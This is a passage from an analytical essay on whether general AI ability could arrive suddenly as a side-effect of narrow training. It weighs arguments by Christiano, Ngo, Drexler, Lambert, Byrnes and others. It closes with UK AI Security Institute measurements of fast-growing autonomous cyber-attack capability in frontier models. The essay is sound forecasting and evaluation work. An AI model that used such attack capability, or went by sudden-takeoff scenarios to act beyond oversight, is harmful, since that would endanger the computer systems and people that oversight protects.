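According to Interconnects, a technical reason for training the fields separately is that a single run on mathematics, code and longer computer tasks eventually improves some abilities at the expense of others. Cheng and colleagues had found that a model trained on six fields usually did about as well in each as a specialist. But their models were smaller and were trained for much less time, so the conflict may appear only when developers train heavily in each field. Separate training also lets teams work on different specialists in parallel.

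The comparison for 2026 is therefore mixed. Specialised training is a cheap way to improve a model in one field, but developers still pay for an extra stage to put the results into a general model. They did this instead of selling the specialised models separately, which suggests that customers value having everything in one system.

It also bears on premise 3. If strong training in mathematics reliably produced general ability, developers would have less need for ten teachers.

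### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected a different outcome. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that people want AI systems to perform tasks, and that a growing collection of services can eventually perform all of them, which he calls comprehensive AI services. One of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep up with demand without a single general agent at its centre. His standard example is a translation service, which could be far better than any human translator and still do nothing but translate.

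In his view, an AGI agent (one system that pursues broad goals of its own) offers no compelling extra value. People might still build one, but probably in a world that already had superhuman services for most purposes. An AGI that appeared suddenly in that world would have competitors that could already do most of what it does. This is close to the half of Christiano's condition in which general ability adds little.

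The whole collection would gain abilities one service at a time, which is a reason to expect gradual progress. But the service that develops other services would need something very like general ability, because it has to deal with tasks nobody has automated yet. Drexler accepts this, and equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities in general. His proposal puts general ability in the development process, as DeepMind did when it trained a separate AlphaZero for each game. He also expects AI systems that automate AI research to speed up progress. If the development service improved suddenly, the rest of the collection could expand suddenly too.

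Drexler would probably reply to Garfinkel's points about uncertainty and coordination by saying that automated development will make new specialised systems quickly and manage them well. Garfinkel considers this reply and is unsure whether it is convincing in the long run.

Drexler expected developers to build broad capabilities by combining well-focused ones. The systems now sold fit that description only partly, since a customer can get a translation, a recipe and a corrected spreadsheet from one model. Where specialist teachers train such a model, its development resembles his account more than the finished product does. Products have also acquired separate parts, though a general model still determines when each is used. GPT-4 at first answered every question from its weights alone, while Interconnects notes that by 2025 ChatGPT also needed search, memory and a way to run code.

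Drexler anticipated part of this. He argued that a system can have wide knowledge of the world while its task stays limited, and that such knowledge could improve translation. He was right that a good translation service would draw on broad text, but he seems to have overestimated how much more it would then cost to offer everything else the same model can do.

### Lambert on broad and narrow AI

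Nathan Lambert, who has helped train several open language models, made a related argument in his newsletter Interconnects in April 2025. He was replying to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems speed up AI research until progress becomes explosive. Lambert described current AI as broad and saw no sign that language models were following the path of AlphaGo, which became far stronger than any human through reinforcement learning in a narrow field.

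AlphaGo could practise in a setting that included everything relevant to its task. The rules of Go never change, and the end of each game shows who won. Research and software engineering are not bounded in this way, and most of the work has no simple score. Lambert therefore expected AI to become reliable at many things it could do only 1 to 5 per cent of the time, but not to become strong enough in any field to change it fundamentally.

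He gives one example from his own work. While training a model called Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of practice material on following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this lucky and doubts that researchers could make steady progress by looking for similar gains. The example supports premise 3 a little, but the gain was modest, and the team noticed it because it was already measuring many abilities.

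Later evidence has gone against parts of the 2025 essay. Lambert wrote that ability in the fields people measured was still growing but not accelerating, while Epoch AI has since estimated that the pace nearly doubled after April 2024. He also expected software to remain much the same, but by March 2026 Interconnects was describing AI tools as abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs. His claim about breadth has held up better, because the models that made these gains were general.

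### What the laboratories say they want

The companies that build these models have aimed at general ability from the start. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that its plan since 2010 has been to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), a DeepMind team wrote that it had set out to create a single algorithm for a wide range of tasks, a central goal of general AI in its view. The algorithm learned to play 49 Atari games, though it needed a separately trained network for each.

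OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement discussed the benefits and dangers of human-level AI. The company's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits the company to trying to build AGI directly. Christiano's essay also appeared in 2018.

A mission statement is weak evidence of what a company does each day, since it also helps attract staff and investors. Both companies spent much of the 2010s on games, but they chose those games partly to develop methods they could use elsewhere, and they later put far more money into general language models. DeepMind adopted its aim before general ability was of much commercial use, which is earlier than Christiano's reply requires. Premise 1 is false as a description of what the leading laboratories want, but it may still be true of much of their training, as in Ngo's version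 of the argument.

### Is an automated researcher a narrow target?

OpenAI's most specific current target looks narrower than AGI. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company repeats its aim to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It reports that it already has an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities.

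Some parts of AI research are narrow tasks in the strict sense. An agent can run repeated experiments to lower a model's prediction error, because each result is a single number. In Interconnects, Lambert argues that this part of research is easy to automate, but that the best researchers have to manage many measures at once and make many ideas work together. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in a model's final training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He also says that AutoML, an attempt to automate the design of machine-learning systems, caused excitement during his doctorate between 2017 and 2022 but never changed his job.

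A commenter under Lambert's 2025 essay replied that *AI 2027* already assumes systems that beat people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data and the search for new approaches. If OpenAI means the same by a researcher, its target requires a good deal of general ability, because the system would have to choose questions, interpret surprising results and judge when a better score was worth having. It might still be useless at work outside research, such as settling a divorce or running a school.

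The systems it builds needn't have that limit. A system that could do all of AI research could presumably train another to handle divorces, which is how Drexler's service for developing services would work. General ability could then rise quickly from work on one job. OpenAI would have intended that rise, since the company announced the target well in advance and wants the researcher precisely because it would improve other systems. Measuring progress towards the target is harder than announcing it, though, and the parts of research that are easiest to score are the ones Lambert considers too narrow.

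## How researchers who aim at general ability can still be surprised

The leading laboratories want general ability, but training can reward only what somebody has found a way to score. Ngo's version of the side-effect argument depends on this difference between what laboratories want and what training can reward. The people funding the training could still be wrong about when a system will become general or which change will cause this.

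### Ideas that arrive late

Researchers may overlook or dismiss something important. Ngo gives the example of neural networks, which much of the field gave up on after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) described the limits of simple ones. He also suspects that people who had never seen animals learn from one another would not have predicted that chimpanzees could gain a great deal from it. AI researchers may likewise be unable to guess what their systems lack.

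The delay with neural networks was long. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, dates networks with several layers to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010. But oversight was only part of the cause. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* that people in the 1990s had pretty good ideas but computers too small to show that the ideas worked. An idea that can't work yet doesn't build up an overhang while people ignore it, so only part of those 43 years supports Ngo's argument.

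Ngo expects Christiano to reply that other fields must have overlooked big ideas too, yet in AI Impacts' historical record the measures people cared about seldom jumped. Ngo thinks AI is different because people design a ship or a gun part by part, whereas a training procedure does most of the design of a neural network.

### When computing power multiplies an idea

Ngo thinks the very fast growth in computing power available for AI could make a late idea more disruptive. If ideas and computing power are substitutes, each can make up for a lack of the other, so steady growth in computing power keeps progress smooth between new ideas. If they are complements, an idea achieves more when more computing power is available, so an idea that comes late produces a bigger jump.

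The second case needs a further condition, as a small calculation shows. Suppose computing power doubles every year and a system's ability is the square root of it, so ability doubles every two years. The table compares the effect of three ideas if researchers find them when computing power is 100 and if they find them four years later, when it is 1,600. The figures in brackets give each leap in years of progress on the old trend.

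| What the idea does | Found early | Found four years later |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 points to ability | 10 to 20 (2 years) | 40 to 50 (0.6 years) |
| Triples ability | 10 to 30 (3.2 years) | 40 to 120 (3.2 years) |
| Makes ability one-tenth of computing power | No change | 40 to 160 (4 years) |

An idea that triples ability adds 20 points if it comes early, when ability is at 10, and 80 points if it comes late, when ability is at 40, but both jumps equal just over three years of progress. Delay makes the jump equal more years of progress only if the idea also makes ability rise faster as computing power grows.

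Some ideas in AI may surprise even researchers who aim at general ability. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) mentions a comparison of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design. As computing power increased, the two designs improved along different curves. But the transformer's advantage took years to emerge. Sutskever says no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced it used more than 64 chips, and he agreed with Patel that it became standard only as people tested it with more computing power. A company that found an equally good idea today could scale it up much faster, because the large data centres already exist.

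Ngo's best guess is that ideas and computing power used to be substitutes, when researchers wrote a lot of knowledge into each system by hand, as Deep Blue's team did. Researchers now prefer general methods that can use any amount of computing power, so he finds it more plausible that the two are now complements, though he is very uncertain. He would rather compare AI with fields that depend directly on something getting exponentially cheaper, such as DNA sequencing, than with technology in general.

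### Training that nobody can see into

Unlike bridge engineers, who know what each part of a bridge is for, the developers of a neural network don't know what most of its weights do or what changes when training adjusts them. Ngo thinks this makes them more likely to miss an important idea, because their intuitions have little connection with what makes the network work.

For example, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has produced strategies that the developers did not choose. Willison (2025) quotes a review of 2025 in which Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that models trained on mathematics and code puzzles spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning to humans, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

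Developers might be surprised by a model's ability because they can't see inside the model, but that doesn't mean the ability appeared suddenly. The model trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles picked up its habits of checking and verifying gradually, but a developer who tested only the finished model would have seen them all at once.

Ngo's remaining reason is the closest to what laboratories now do. Developers may know which ability they want but be unable to train for it, because good feedback is hard to provide or nobody can build the right training environment. They would then train on tasks they can measure and hope the skills carry over to other tasks, as with GPT-3. Ngo calls the result capabilities misspecification, meaning that the AI's abilities aren't quite the ones people wanted. In that case, developers' desire for useful AI would do little to prevent a sudden jump in ability.

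According to Ngo, Christiano thinks this may have affected individual training processes but has not so far mattered for the field as a whole. Ngo finds that plausible, but he expects the problem to grow as systems generalise more widely in ways people don't understand, just as many researchers expect it to become harder to make AI systems do what their designers intend. This prediction rests on an analogy, and Ngo gives no case in which the whole field was unable to train for something it wanted and then got it suddenly.

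### Is it enough to select for usefulness?

Shah answers, as he did about evolution, that it matters what people select for, not how clever they are. He would find a jump much more believable if Ngo could show that people don't select AI systems for intelligence.

He also found it strange to expect more jumps from less capable researchers, because better understanding leads to more fundamental discoveries, which can themselves cause jumps, as nuclear physics did. Ngo agreed that progress would be smoother if researchers were incapable of big breakthroughs. He worries instead about researchers who can make them but spend long periods looking in the wrong direction.

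Shah's answer explains several years of progress better than it explains a single training run. Within a run, each adjustment to the model follows the score on the training tasks. People judge usefulness much less often, when they compare models or decide what to train next. Over the years, these decisions should keep general ability roughly in line with what customers will pay for. But within a run, an ability that nobody is scoring could improve a lot before anyone judges it. Developers can test a model during a run, but only for abilities they have thought to test.

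People also can't select a system that nobody has built. A restaurant owner who tastes every new dish and keeps the best will steadily improve her menu, but she can't discover a spice this way if none of her cooks has tried it. Once one of them does, the food may improve a great deal in a week. So Shah has a good answer to the claim that nobody is aiming at general ability, but a weaker one to the claim that an overlooked idea could leave an overhang.

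Ngo's own estimates seem to make a jump much more likely than he thinks. As a reader told him, they imply an 85 per cent chance that at least one of the two conditions for Christiano's reply fails. Ngo explained that he had changed his mind only slightly because the further he went into the argument, the less sure he was that he was still discussing what mattered. His caution seems right, because one condition was that people will continually pursue *every* simple and powerful improvement to their AIs, and progress could be fairly steady even if they missed several.

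### Do separate skills add up to general learning?

The dispute has recently turned to training environments, which are practice settings where a model attempts a task and receives a score. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build them for skills such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. He argues that there is no point in training these skills in advance if AI systems will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

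Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said they could easily train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses what makes human workers valuable, which is that they can learn such a task from a few explanations. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and it isn't worth building a separate training process for every small task in every workplace.

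Sutskever has a similar complaint. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first, but with even more practice. He suspects that teams unintentionally base their training environments on the public tests they want models to do well on. If skills also transfer poorly to other tasks, this would help explain why models do so much better on tests than at work.

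Evolution may have prepared people to see and move well, but it can't have prepared them for programming, which is too recent. Sutskever concludes that people probably have a better way of learning in general. He believes that some principle of machine learning could reproduce it, but says he can't discuss his ideas about it freely.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the opposing view in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*. He said that Anthropic wants its training environments to be varied enough for a model to generalise, and doesn't try to cover every possible skill. He compared this to what happened earlier with text. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary writing and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could continue patterns it had never seen, such as a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei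 thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

He says Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks a program can check to tasks it can't. His remaining doubt is about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. If progress falls short, he expects the reason to be that models' skills generalise only partly to such work.

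*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* answers Patel more bluntly, saying that laboratories train on environments because that clearly works and learning on the job doesn't. Patel infers what laboratories believe from what they buy, which is indeed weak evidence, because a company with customers would pay to train models on Excel tasks this year even if it expected a much better learner in two years. He has a stronger reply to the claim that companies need the environments only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then solve the problem of learning. He points out that such a researcher wouldn't need to make slides for consultants, yet laboratories train models to do it.

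The evidence so far lies between these positions. In the transfer experiments, skills spread mostly to fields that the original training text probably covered well, and the most reliable way to broaden a model's skills was to train it on more fields. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 later rose, which suggests that models got better at unfamiliar games, though perhaps partly through practice on similar ones.

Neither view clearly predicts a jump. If Patel is right, developers will add skills one at a time. He also expects learning on the job to improve gradually, with one laboratory getting it to work to some degree and others copying and improving it, and he thinks reaching human level may take another 5 to 10 years. Amodei's comparison with text leaves more room for a sudden change, because he says generalisation appeared only once the training data became broad. If environments follow the same course,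 models could remain patchy until the range of tasks is wide enough and then improve at many things at once. But GPT-2 was still far worse than specialised systems at most tasks, so generalisation from text started at a low level.

### A different algorithm, built on purpose

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects general ability to arrive suddenly when somebody discovers an algorithm that works more like the human brain, a route unrelated to task environments. He thinks language models will never be able to run large projects alone, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, though he doesn't argue for this in *Foom & Doom 1*.

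He cites the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as evidence that such an algorithm exists. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning system made of about 100 million similar units. The whole brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet that one design enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

Byrnes guesses that this algorithm could be trained to human level on something like one gaming graphics card. Once it did anything impressive, he thinks it would need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at figuring things out in essentially every field. He says *AI 2027* envisages millions of person-years of research for the same improvement. He expects the improvement to take no more than two years, and he doesn't rule out that it could all happen in a single training run.

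He thinks most of the work comes before anyone notices the algorithm. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human writing, but imitation also limits how capable they can become. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human player was hard, but getting it far beyond that level took little more work.

If Byrnes is right, most of the early warning that Christiano relies on disappears. A weak version of Byrnes's algorithm would have to compete with language models that already did the same jobs better, so it would attract little money or attention. But its developers wouldn't need much money, because they could work with few chips.

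An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful and simple method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely remain undiscovered for years after they become possible. He gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases, and points out that a million-dollar prize hasn't produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. But nobody spent billions of dollars on suitcase design, whereas Byrnes says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, without success. This shows that the method is hard to find, but it gives no reason to think the last steps will be easy.

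A second objection is that speed, size and the ability to copy a system could make up for its weaknesses before it reached human level, which would spread the gains over a longer period. Byrnes replies that slow progress requires an obstacle that is slow to remove, and he can't see what it would be. That is a weak reason for confidence, because engineers often discover obstacles only when they try to build something. A commenter under the essay expects the transition to take six months to a few years, possibly a decade, and says this doesn't depend much on language models reaching superintelligence.

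*New Paradigms Won't Save You* discusses how different from existing methods a method for AGI would need to be. It lists landmarks since the transformer, including the training that produced chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Developers added both to existing language models. Another addition of that size would start from what those models can already do. Byrnes's algorithm would have far less in common with them and would have to start again, so its abilities could rise much more steeply.

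Byrnes's researchers would be trying to build AGI and would succeed suddenly, so general ability isn't a side-effect in his story. That makes premise 1 false, and premise 2 fails because the ability they are aiming for increases suddenly, much as Yudkowsky expects. The warning signs would also be different. If general ability came as a side-effect of training on narrow tasks, developers might notice it by testing their models on tasks they weren't trained on. On Byrnes's account, developers who tested language models this way would find nothing unusual, and the signs would be in research papers about small experimental systems.

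### Cyber skills as a measured case

Skill at attacking computer systems is a possible side-effect that people have measured over time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates the length of the tasks a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

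In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether these results are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

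The size of the break is hard to measure because the tests are too easy for these models. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, to keep the results comparable. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a length.

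Even a large break from the trend would be a small jump in years of progress. If the trend doubles every 4.7 months, a model that can do tasks four times as long as the trend predicts is only about nine months ahead. To be ten years ahead, a model would have to go from tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, which is Sonnet 4.5's level, to tasks that take an expert more than a thousand years.

The skill does seem to have been largely a side-effect. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks, and that its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks, which fits a broad improvement better than preparation for one field. But outsiders can't check what the training contained, and ordinary programming material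 probably includes a lot about finding and fixing security flaws.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyber skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a more cautious statement from AISI, that further increases could follow quickly if the skill is a by-product of broader gains.

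A comparison with software engineering, which developers were certainly training for, gives little support to premise 4. Using METR's results, AISI calculates that the length of software tasks models could complete doubled every 4.2 months, against 4.7 months for cyber tasks. So up to February 2026, cyber skill, the side-effect, improved about as fast as software skill, the target. Ordinary transfer between related skills would explain that. AISI gives no new doubling time for cyber tasks that includes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so we can't tell from its figures whether cyber skill has since been improving faster than software skill.

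The case also reverses premise 3, in which work on narrow tasks produces general ability. Anthropic worked on broad abilities, and a specific skill came with them. Laboratories that aim at general ability should expect more surprises like this, because a broad improvement can affect tasks that nobody thought to test. They may also need to test the same model again. AISI had already reported on one version of Mythos Preview when it received a newer one, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks.
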